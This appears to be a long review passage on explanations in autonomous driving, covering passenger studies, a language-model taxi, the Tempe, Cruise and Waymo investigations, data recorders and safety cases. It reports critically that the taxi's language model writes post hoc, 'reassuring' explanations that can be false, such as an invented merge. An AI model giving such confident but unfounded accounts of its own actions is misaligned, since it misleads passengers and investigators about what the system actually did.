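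The experiment gives no evidence that specific messages by themselves made passengers feel safer. According to the paper's abstract, they did when errors were few, but the difference was 0.04 points and not statistically significant. Errors had a much clearer effect. Anxiety was more than a point higher and perceived safety about a point lower with 50 per cent errors than with 5 per cent.

The wish to take over was significantly stronger with 50 per cent errors than with vague messages, but not significantly stronger than with 5 per cent errors. An earlier paper, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), gave the same averages for the first two rides and reported that specific messages strengthened the wish even with few errors (p = 0.037). The later paper multiplies its p-values by three because it compares three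 rides. The same correction would raise 0.037 to 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the effect of specificity on this wish remains uncertain.

The study also measured only the wish to take over, because nobody could take control. A passenger who agrees with "I had the feeling to take over" might never touch a real wheel, or might grab it at a bad moment. The study can't support the 2023 paper's conclusion that explanations reduce anxiety and make passengers feel safer, because it had no ride without messages for comparison.

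### A test on real roads

In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested explanations with passengers in real vehicles rather than a simulator. The passengers saw the explanations through a mixed-reality system, which adds computer graphics to a view of the actual surroundings. The researchers compared displays of what the car perceived, what its software attended to, and both together. They also compared displays that stayed on throughout with displays that appeared only in risky situations. They measured usability, trust, perceived safety, situational awareness and mental effort.

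The perception display improved the first four without adding mental effort, even though it showed no causes. Kim and colleagues also found that a traffic risk estimate could determine when to show an explanation, which particularly helped passengers who felt overwhelmed.

These results are useful to a designer, but they concern how a display affects people rather than how faithful it is. The method was a "Wizard of Oz" setup, in which a person secretly does some of the work that participants attribute to the machine. If that person did the driving, nothing on the display could have caused the car's actions, which was also true of the human-driven recordings in the CW-Net research.

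### When to speak

People would soon tire of a car that explained everything. In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) collected explanations for 1,103 driving clips and measured how necessary an explanation was in each. According to *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), their results show that people favour explanations in emergencies and near-crashes. The same paper describes a study by Haspiel and colleagues in which drivers preferred to hear the explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards.

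Those two preferences can conflict, because the emergencies in which people most want an explanation often leave no time for one before the car acts, as in Molly's case. Explaining beforehand works much better for a lane change or a planned stop.

In *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026), 41 passengers rode in virtual reality with two versions of a spoken assistant. One announced every event immediately. The other spoke immediately, spoke after 20 seconds or stayed silent, following a fixed plan based on the event's importance and what the passenger was doing. Passengers rated each event from 1 to 7. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the assistant that always spoke and the second is for the selective one.

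| Event and passenger's activity | Selective assistant | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49 | 4.71 / 2.39 |
| Roadworks, watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63 | 3.85 / 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle, phone task with breaks | Immediate | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46 | 5.88 / 5.93 |
| Later arrival time, phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.17 / 5.20 | 4.02 / 2.56 | 3.98 / 4.22 |
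| Blocked drop-off point, watching a video | Delayed | 4.05 / 5.00 | 4.34 / 2.51 | 5.10 / 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown, watching a video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20 | 4.39 / 2.20 | 3.56 / 2.44 |

Delayed messages interrupted passengers less without clearly being less useful. Leaving the message out also reduced interruption, but passengers valued having it, most of all when a pedestrian crossed in plain view.

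For the emergency vehicle, both assistants played the same recording at the same moment, yet passengers rated the selective one 0.56 points more interrupting, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps a voice stands out more after a period of silence. Because context can shift a rating by about half a point, the overall gain in appropriateness, from 4.50 to 5.09, is less certain than the fall in interruption, from 3.71 to 2.14.

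Average trust was almost the same for the two assistants, at 4.95 and 4.96, but individual passengers differed. Those who already trusted automated cars tended to give the selective assistant higher trust ratings than the talkative one, while those with little trust tended to do the reverse (*r* = 0.72). One participant said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." A single setting for every passenger would therefore suit one group but not the other.

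### What makes people want an explanation

Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose a theory of when people need an explanation. The need can arise when the car behaves unexpectedly, such as by stopping on an empty road, or when an object doesn't belong in the scene, such as a mattress on a motorway. They also argue that the car should take account of what the person has seen. Telling a driver that the car is slowing for a pedestrian is redundant if the driver has already noticed her, but may be critical to safety if not.

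The field data behind this theory come from 37 experienced drivers, including instructors, who talked about their driving in real traffic. Initial findings indicate that experts explain themselves differently in different situations. This can help designers decide what the car should say, but it doesn't show when passengers want to hear it. The team's study of passengers is still to come.

The ratings from *When2Talk* suggest a problem with the rule about redundant explanations. Passengers who were watching the road could see the pedestrian, yet they rated the spoken message nearly twice as useful as silence. Without the message, they couldn't tell whether the car had detected her, at least until it slowed down. A system that tracks a person's gaze and drops the message once they have looked at the hazard would save a driver some effort, but it would withhold this confirmation from an anxious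 passenger.

### A language model that decides when to explain

Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, built a simulated taxi that explains itself only when it can't do what the passenger asked. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns a spoken request into "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop", and asks the passenger to confirm.
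2. A separate network, trained by trial and error, controls the car's speed. At each step it picks one of seven changes, from 3 metres per second slower to 3 metres per second faster.
3. A second use of the language model compares the request with the car's action and a short text about the surroundings. Its instructions are to call for an explanation only if the action "clearly conflicts or delays the user's request for a clear safety reason".
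4. If it does, a third use of the model writes one or two sentences that give "the most safety-relevant nearby reason" in a "friendly and reassuring tone".

The rule in the third step is a sensible way to limit unnecessary explanations, because a passenger who asked for speed will wonder why the car is slowing. But the rule also requires a clear safety reason for the model to speak. The text about the surroundings covers only speeds, the vehicle ahead, traffic lights and crossings, so it contains no such reason when the car brakes hard for steam. If the model followed its instructions, it would stay silent when the passenger most needed an explanation.

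The fourth step is post hoc. The language model has no information about what caused the driving network's action, so it infers a likely reason from the scene. Suppose the car slows because the vehicle ahead is 8 metres away, while a pedestrian is on a crossing 40 metres ahead. The model may well give the pedestrian as the reason, because she matters more for safety. The passenger would find this convincing, even though the car would have slowed if she had not been there.

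One published example shows how easily an explanation can go wrong. The taxi tells its passenger that it is accelerating "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead", but the simulated road has one lane in each direction and the car can't change lanes, so it wasn't merging. Braoui and colleagues present the message as a representative success. They judged the explanations by reading them and tested none on passengers.

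They did measure the first step, where the model interpreted 32 of 33 requests correctly. It misinterpreted one request to stop as a request to drive more carefully. The confirmation question lets the passenger correct such an error, but it also delays an emergency stop.

### False reassurance, distraction and overload

The taxi's invented merge is an example of false reassurance, or confidence that the facts don't support. Vague wording can have the same effect. In the simulator study by Omeiza and colleagues, anxiety was more than a point lower with vague messages than with specific ones that were wrong half the time. One participant said that with general terms, "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings", an impression that came only from the wording. A company with poor recognition software could use vague messages to calm passengers without improving the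 software.

The 2023 paper by Omeiza and colleagues cites research in which placebo explanations, which contain no helpful information, had positive effects on people. A rise in trust is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has informed anyone.

One remedy is to show the system's uncertainty. Omeiza and colleagues describe a display by A. Kunze and others that did this with an animated heartbeat. It helped operators calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation. Another remedy is to drop instructions like "reassuring tone" and include in the message what the system could not determine. "I braked for something I could not identify" would have been a good message on the night of the steam, and any worry it caused the passenger would have been justified.

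Distraction is a different problem, because even a true and relevant message takes attention away from the road. Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* reports a simulator study with 39 participants. Drivers preferred more information, but they may have responded more slowly to road hazards when they received it. This is a reason not to let safety drivers choose their display by preference alone.

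*Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* draws on Koo's research to argue that constant explanations can overload drivers, giving them messages faster than they can make sense of them. It suggests alerting drivers only when an automated decision begins, conditions change substantially, a sensor fails or the car needs them to take over.

Designers can also change the form of the message. A. Kunze and others put information about uncertainty at the edge of the driver's vision so that drivers didn't have to keep checking the instruments, which reduced their workload and improved takeovers. For passengers, several participants in *When2Talk* suggested a brief acknowledgement first and the details later. For example, the car could say "Ambulance behind, pulling over" at the time and give the new arrival time afterwards.

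These remedies can conflict. An uncertainty display gives a safety driver one more thing to watch, and a message short enough to avoid distraction may leave out the uncertainty and so give false reassurance. Takeovers improved with the display at the edge of vision, which is encouraging because it suggests that a driver can take in uncertainty without reading a sentence.

### What simulators and video clips leave out

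Simulators let researchers stage a near-collision or make half of a car's messages wrong without endangering anyone. But participants know they can't be hurt, so a mislabelled cyclist may make them much less anxious than it would on a real road. Being asked to report their anxiety may instead make it stronger. In *When2Talk*, the ride stopped for a questionnaire after the first event of each pair, which probably made participants pay more attention to the messages than commuters would.

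Video clips leave out even more of the ride, because viewers don't feel the car move. In *TimelyTale*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues recorded when passengers in a vehicle wanted explanations, and found that the sense of bodily movement and physiological signals were key to predicting those moments. Studies based on clips can identify situations that look as if they need explaining, but may miss ones that passengers feel, such as a jolt on an apparently empty road.

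The participants also differ from the people who will use the results. Everyone in *When2Talk* was between 19 and 30, and 33 of the 41 had never been in an automated vehicle. Professional safety drivers have training and spend whole shifts watching one system, so findings about ordinary drivers may not apply to them.

Sessions in the *When2Talk* and Omeiza studies lasted about an hour or less. Rakotonirainy and colleagues expect people to stop needing explanations for behaviour they have seen many times, but to want them again when something new or risky happens. If so, a passenger on a fiftieth ride may have stopped listening to spoken explanations by the time an important one is given.

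## How is a driving decision explained after a crash?

After a serious crash, investigators go through everything the car recorded. They secure the data and build a timeline. They then establish what the software detected, how it classified each object and where each command came from, and replay the scene with changes. Finally, they ask how the company allowed a car with the fault onto the road.

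The fullest public example is the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, which Gilpin simulated. The test vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents without assigning blame or liability, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

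### Securing the data

The investigators relied heavily on Uber. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual supplement, Uber gave them a summary of the relevant data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The group that prepared the supplement also included an Uber manager and a Volvo director. Such reliance is hard to avoid because few outsiders can read a company's logs, but it gives the company some control over what investigators see.

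Volvo's control modules had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their record of the car's movements matched Uber's data. But they held nothing about how Uber's software had classified the woman, so that part of the timeline comes from Uber's system alone.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

The table condenses the NTSB's timeline, with speeds converted from miles per hour. The sensors detected the woman with only brief interruptions, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

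| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (unknown object) | Stays where it is | None |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stays where it is | None |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above | None |
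| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stays where it is | None |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | None |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it to the right |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 63 | No change | No change | Operator turns the wheel |

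Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the woman's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an "other" object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Neither prediction allowed for a person walking across the road. The software had 5.6 seconds of sensor data on her crossing, but it kept discarding the positions that would have shown her path.

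This timeline corrects the simpler sequence, and the figure of 1.3 seconds, in NTSB's preliminary report of 2018.

Before hitting the pedestrian, the car slowed from 72 to 63 km/h for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan that the software had made 3.6 seconds before the impact. Someone who had only the speeds could easily conclude, wrongly, that the car had braked late for her.

### Tracing the missing brake command

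Uber's software, Volvo's emergency braking or the human operator could have braked hard, and none of them did so in time.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. After that second, the car braked if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

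At 1.2 seconds the car was moving at 19.3 metres per second and, judging by the logged speeds, was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Stopping in that distance would have taken a deceleration of 8.5 m/s², which is above the limit.

It is tempting to blame the one-second delay alone. A rough calculation, which ignores the lag in the brakes and the woman's own movement, gives these impact speeds if the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds:

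- with the full 7 m/s² at once, 29 km/h
- with braking that built up at 5 m/s³, as Uber's limit required, 49 km/h
- with a build-up of 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, 35 km/h

The actual speed was 63 km/h. Removing the delay would have helped, but much of the benefit depended on a second setting that a short account of the crash would probably leave out.

Volvo's emergency braking was off because Uber's system disabled it whenever the car drove itself. Both companies said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and that the brake module could not rank competing commands. The operator looked down for five of the last six seconds. She turned the wheel just before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

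### What came from logs and what came from people

The times, speeds, classifications, predicted paths and planned actions come from the logs. The reasons for the design come mostly from Uber, whose engineers said they added the one-second delay because they feared false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The car's data cannot confirm that this was their reason.

Investigators could check some statements against records. The operator said her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet recorded no input from her for more than 19 minutes, and a streaming service's records showed that her phone had been playing a television programme.

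The logs also had gaps. Because of a communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether the gentle slowing at 0.2 seconds had begun before the operator took over.

A larger gap is the lack of a consistent explanation for the misclassification. In one passage of its report, NTSB attributes the error to the absence of a crossing and a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers. Elsewhere, it says the software could identify pedestrians away from crossings but gave them no expected path, and it attributes the failure to the difficulty of recognising objects. The second explanation fits the described design better. The logs show that the software got the class wrong, but finding out why would take further tests, such as replaying the scene without the bicycle.

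### Replaying the crash with changes

Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with its own emergency braking switched on, varying the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. This supports the view that disabling the system mattered, but Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. The system worked for pedestrians at car speeds up to 43 mph (69 km/h), roughly the car's speed when it would have activated, so it would have been operating near its limit. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, independently repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

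Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the September 2018 version of its software. This newer version classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have braked more than 4 seconds before it. The result suggests that the software had improved, but it is weak evidence about what caused the crash, because Uber had by then changed how the software kept an object's history, predicted jaywalking and handled emergencies, among other things. A counterfactual test would change one of these at a time.

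### From the software to the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safety culture, as well as Arizona's thin oversight of testing and the woman's crossing while impaired by drugs. Its statement of probable cause does not mention the software.

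The evidence for these organisational causes came from outside the driving system. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017. Its inward-facing cameras could have shown operators using their phones, but managers seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's before the crash. She had looked down towards where her phone was for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber's training covered jaywalking pedestrians, whom its operators met regularly, so the company knew of a hazard its software did not allow for.

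Whether the software or the operator "caused" the crash depends partly on what each is compared with. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard about two seconds before impact. Software that kept the woman's tracking history might also have stopped the car in time. An engineer fixing the software and a manager supervising operators need different parts of the answer.

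### San Francisco, 2023: a wrong judgement after the impact

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her at 30 km/h, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on for about 6 metres with her underneath it. Driving on was the error that a better system would clearly have avoided, and it came after the collision, unlike the decisive errors in Tempe.

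A filing by Cruise (2024) with a California regulator contains a technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent traced the second movement through these steps:

1. The woman was lying in the road, and just before the impact the relevant lidar sensors could see only her raised leg.
2. The software that judged where the car had been hit used a poor estimate of her position and concluded that the impact was on the side.
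3. A side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal one would have called for an emergency stop.
4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, so it moved off to look for a place to stop.
5. The left rear wheel began to turn differently from the others. The software registered a fault and stopped the car.

The car had briefly detected the woman's legs but never classified or tracked them. An observer could also misread the last step, thinking the car stopped because it had finally detected her.

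Exponent calls the misjudged impact the "root cause" and the map error a contributing factor. A counterfactual test might not support that ranking. If the car moved only because both errors occurred together, correcting either one would have kept it still. Classification, which mattered so much in Tempe, did not affect the second movement, because the software responded the same way to anything the car hit that was not a vehicle.

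Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would not have driven on without checking. Cruise hired Exponent and supplied the data, and Exponent does not guarantee that the data is complete. The public version of the report has long redactions to protect business information, so outsiders cannot check the most detailed part of the argument.

### What Cruise told regulators

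The same filing includes a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel of how Cruise passed this information on. Within minutes, a 14-second clip was available, but it ended before the dragging. Cruise gave the police a copy, and in exchange they let it take the car back to its own premises instead of impounding it. The full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 the next morning, but no employee was notified until 6:28. By then, an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman under it, and had posted this to colleagues at 3:45.

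More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials that day. Cruise planned to let the full video "speak for itself" and showed it, or tried to, at the meetings. Nobody pointed out the second movement, and poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it clearly in three of the meetings. The press saw only a shorter clip that stopped before the Cruise car hit the woman.

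That clip accurately showed that the Nissan had hit her first, which early news stories had left out, but it did not give the public an account of what Cruise's own car did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, partly because, it said, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership at Cruise and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that the company had meant to mislead them. The firm reviewed over 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It did not interview the regulators, and a forensic check could not establish which video the DMV had seen. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the review quotes Cruise's internal discussions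 at length but contains nothing about General Motors' own.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

US traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In October 2025, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into Waymo, citing a media report that one of its cars had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Texas officials then reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), and Waymo recalled its vehicles in December to update the software.

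Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a case in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for an oncoming school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

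The preliminary report does not establish whether human error caused the pass. Investigators would need to know what the software itself had classified, with what confidence, and which images the assistant saw. They could also replay the scene with the answer "Yes", or with no answer. If the car waited both times, the wrong answer triggered the pass. Investigators would still need to find out why Waymo's design let one mistaken reply override a correct stop, and whether the assistant had a clear view and enough time.

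Several other drivers also passed the bus, some before the assistant replied. The external cameras on the bus give investigators a record that Waymo doesn't control. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that NTSB later expanded its investigation to include a pass on 25 March.

Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Neither statement explains why the cars passed the buses.

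### Why Waymo left the freeways

Waymo's public statements about freeways in November 2026 have the same gap. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, and Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every US market where it offered them. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports the DMV's reasons. Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and the DMV called this an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars drove into one such zone on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

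Waymo's spokesperson said that the company had "temporarily restricted" freeway rides, that testing with specialists at the wheel would continue, and that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. In the remarks reported by ABC News, the spokesperson did not explain the pause or the cars' behaviour. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, attributes the pause to the incidents and the regulator's response. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

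Three cars in one construction zone suggest a shared cause, such as the same software, the same outdated map or the same remote instruction. A low overall crash rate doesn't show which one it was. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates effective corrections, which requires knowing the cause.

### What the law requires cars to record

An event data recorder (EDR) stores data about the car's movement for a few seconds around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) mainly records whether a person or the system was driving, and when that changed. The table summarises the main rules.

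| Rule | Main contents | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 563, for EDRs | Speed, accelerator, brake on or off, seat belts, airbags and the change of speed in the crash | What the software perceived or planned; carmakers need not fit an EDR |
| UN Regulation 160, for EDRs | Similar data in more detail, including steering and stability control | Place, date and time, as well as perception and planning |
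| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane-keeping | Time-stamped entries for activation, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, serious faults and detected collisions | Detected objects, predicted paths and rejected trajectories |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | Similar entries, plus exchanges with a remote operator | Most of the reasoning behind each entry |
| China's GB 39732-2020 (EDRs) and GB 44497-2024 (DSSADs) | Crash data, automated-driving events and some data on the surroundings | A full account of how the software reached its decision |

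EU law has required event data recorders (EDRs) in all new cars since July 2024, and their data must not identify the vehicle or its owner. China's standard for data storage systems for automated driving (DSSAD) took effect in January 2026. Under the older US rule, EDRs record five seconds of data before a crash, at two samples per second. NHTSA decided in December 2024 to increase this to 20 seconds at ten samples per second, but gave carmakers time to comply. US federal rules also require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, but include no equivalent of the UN's DSSAD.

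A conventional EDR might not have saved anything in Tempe. The usual trigger is a change of speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a car of mass *M* hits a person of mass *m* at speed *v* and carries the person along, it loses

*v* × *m* / (*M* + *m*)

A 2,200 kg car that hits a 70 kg person at 63 km/h loses about 2 km/h. Under UN rules, activating a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, also triggers the recorder, but not every car has such a device. Even if the recorder had worked, its data would have shown the car slowing before it hit someone, but not the planned right turn that explained why it slowed.

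DSSAD entries would help establish whether the software or a person was driving. Regulation 157 requires their timestamps to be accurate only to within a second, while the whole emergency in Tempe lasted 1.2 seconds. In the Cruise crash, the entries could have shown a collision and a stopping manoeuvre, but not that the software had misidentified which side of the car was hit.

California law goes further in one respect by requiring self-driving cars to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That would cover the whole Tempe timeline, but a recorder that met only this minimum could miss the dragging in San Francisco, which happened after the impact.

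### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots and other autonomous systems. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states, including the system's decisions where possible. Investigators could use it to find out why a machine acted as it did.

In Tempe, such a recorder would have stored the changes in classification, the discarded history and the one-second delay. Uber's test vehicle already recorded much of this, as companies usually do while developing a system. The proposal would require production cars to keep such data too, preferably in a documented format that investigators can read without the company's help. It would also cover several items the Molly survey left out, such as predictions.

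The recorder can store only what the system makes available, which for an end-to-end model may be little more than unlabelled numbers. A recorder also would not have solved Cruise's main problem with regulators. Cruise had the recording but failed to explain what was on it, so independent access to it would have helped more.

### A stored reasoning trace as evidence

A vision-language-action model could add its reasoning trace to the record. Suppose such a model had been driving in Tempe and had generated the text "Bicycle in the left lane, keep speed" 2.5 seconds before the impact. If the recorder saved the text immediately and protected it from changes, it would be good evidence of what the model generated. This would be much better than prompting the model for an explanation the next day, because the answer would be a new output.

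The trace would not prove that its words caused the car to keep its speed, since in the KAIST experiments rewriting a trace often changed the planned path very little. To test whether they did, investigators would need the camera images, the car's recent motion, and the exact model version and settings, including any random numbers the model used. They would first have to check that a replay reproduced the original trace and trajectory.

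They could then replace the sentence with "Person crossing from the left, brake" and leave everything else unchanged. Because the output can vary, they would run each version many times. If the car keeps its speed in 95 of 100 runs with the original sentence and 93 of 100 with the new one, the words had little influence. If the second number is 10 instead, the words had a strong influence in that scene, though a paraphrase of the original sentence should still leave the result near 95.

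A second test would edit the images instead, for example by removing the bicycle but leaving the woman. This could show whether the bicycle led the model to predict movement along the lane. Finally, the investigators would have to check the command log to see whether the brakes followed the model's trajectory.

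## What part do explanations play in approving a system for the road?

Unlike crash investigators, who explain one past event, an authority that approves a driving system has to judge events that haven't happened yet. Under the newest rules, it bases this judgment on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *The Open Safety Case Framework* (2024) describes the parts of a safety case as claims about the system, evidence such as analyses and tests, and reasoning that connects the two. The developer splits each claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. In a 2023 report, the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA proposed that developers submit such a case to the regulator, which would let them choose their own methods and still give officials something to scrutinise.

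In a safety case, the company explains why it believes the system is safe. The safety case does not have to include the system's explanations of its own decisions, and people disagree about whether it should.

### One claim about cyclists

Suppose a company claims that its car fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with cyclists who have right of way. The table splits this claim into narrower ones.

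| Narrower claim | Test results that would support it | What an explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects cyclists in time | Detection distances in different light and weather, on data not used in training | A heat map that highlights cycle-lane markings, which would be a reason to test cyclists outside cycle lanes |
| The planner slows because of the cyclist | Replays with and without the cyclist | A concept value or reasoning trace that names the cyclist, if tests have shown it to be faithful |
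| The brakes carry out the plan | Stopping distances on dry and wet roads | Almost nothing |
| A backup brakes if the planner doesn't | Tests with the planner's braking disabled | A log that names the source of each brake command |
| Failures stay below 1 in 10,000 | A large number of representative encounters | Nothing |

Only counting failures can support a claim that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. If each encounter is independent and the car fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, this chance must be at most 5 per cent when *p* is exactly 1 in 10,000, which requires about 30,000 encounters without a failure. An explanation gives the reason for a decision but doesn't show how often the car makes it, so it can't replace any of these encounters.

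Explanations matter more for the claims about the planner and the backup. In Motional's track test, the experimental planner received no information about cyclists, and a backup system stopped the car every time. Suppose a safety case assumed that the planner misses 1 cyclist in 100 and the backup independently misses 1 in 1,000. The car would fail once in 100,000 encounters. If the planner in fact misses every cyclist, the car would fail once in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

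A test of 1,000 encounters would still have a 37 per cent chance of showing no failures. The full 30,000 would almost certainly expose the problem, but the car would fail to yield about 30 times. A persistently low value for "close to cyclist" could alert testers to a possible problem after a few encounters, and a simulation with the backup switched off would show whether the planner was at fault.

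Explanations are more useful for challenging a safety case than for supporting one. One faithful record of the planner ignoring a cyclist disproves the claim that it always takes cyclists into account, but many explanations that say "slowing for a cyclist" are weak evidence for that claim if the model would have written them whether or not the cyclist affected its driving. Before a company uses explanations as evidence, it should have to show that they are faithful, for instance by rewriting the text or erasing the cyclist and replaying the scene to see what changes.

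### Five uses of explainable AI

Research offers several ways to produce such evidence. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews 84 publications found in a September 2023 search and identifies five uses of explainable AI. The table gives an example of each use from the review, and a possible application to the cyclist claim.

| Use | Example from the review | For the cyclist claim | Main weakness |
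|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretable design:** people can read the model itself | A traffic-sign classifier that extracts colour and shape, then learns a logical rule | An assessor reads the planner's rule for giving way | Takes a lot of expert knowledge to build |
| **Surrogate model:** a readable model imitates an opaque one | A random forest that predicts a camera detector's score from conditions in the scene | Finds conditions in which the detector tends to miss cyclists | Gives no formal guarantee of safety |
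| **Monitoring:** a readable model checks an opaque one during the drive | A decision tree that checks a learned planner, so far only on lane changes | Rejects a plan that cuts across a cyclist's path | Uses computing time, and may be too simple to recognise danger |
| **Auxiliary explanation:** the system gives extra information about its output | A heat map made by removing lidar points and watching a detector's output change | Shows which laser returns the detector needs to find a cyclist | Can be plausible but wrong |
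| **Validation:** a readable method generates difficult tests | A search for likely failures, described by logical statements about how quantities change over time | Produces a cyclist who swerves around an opening car door | Struggles to find new kinds of scenario |

Surrogates and validation are probably the most useful to an approval authority, because they produce test cases. If a surrogate suggests that the detector misses cyclists at dusk, an engineer can test the detector at dusk, and the result is valid even if the surrogate imitates the detector poorly. An auxiliary explanation offered as direct evidence has no such test behind it. Kuznietsov and colleagues themselves consider heat maps, attention maps and similar methods insufficient for regulations and courts.

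Only five of the reviewed publications dealt with validation, although the review calls safety testing one of the field's most difficult challenges. None presented an end-to-end system with an interpretable design. The work on monitoring and auxiliary explanations included no user studies, so its claims about people's trust were largely untested.

### SafeX

Kuznietsov and colleagues combine these methods in a framework called SafeX. An "explainable monitoring system" sits between the car and its users. It checks the output of perception, planning and control, and uses information from them to answer people's questions.

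In one variant, all three parts are opaque networks with readable additions. A heat map shows what the object detector used, a random forest is used to look for conditions that cause errors, and a concept bottleneck checks the pedestrians the detector identifies. A decision tree checks the planner's decisions, and a separate model simulates alternatives to find what caused those decisions. In the other variant, the parts themselves are readable. Perception uses named concepts, the planner searches a tree of manoeuvres such as "change lane left", and the controller adjusts a network's commands in a traceable way to keep them within safe limits. Readable parts could also take over when a monitor reports a problem with an opaque one.

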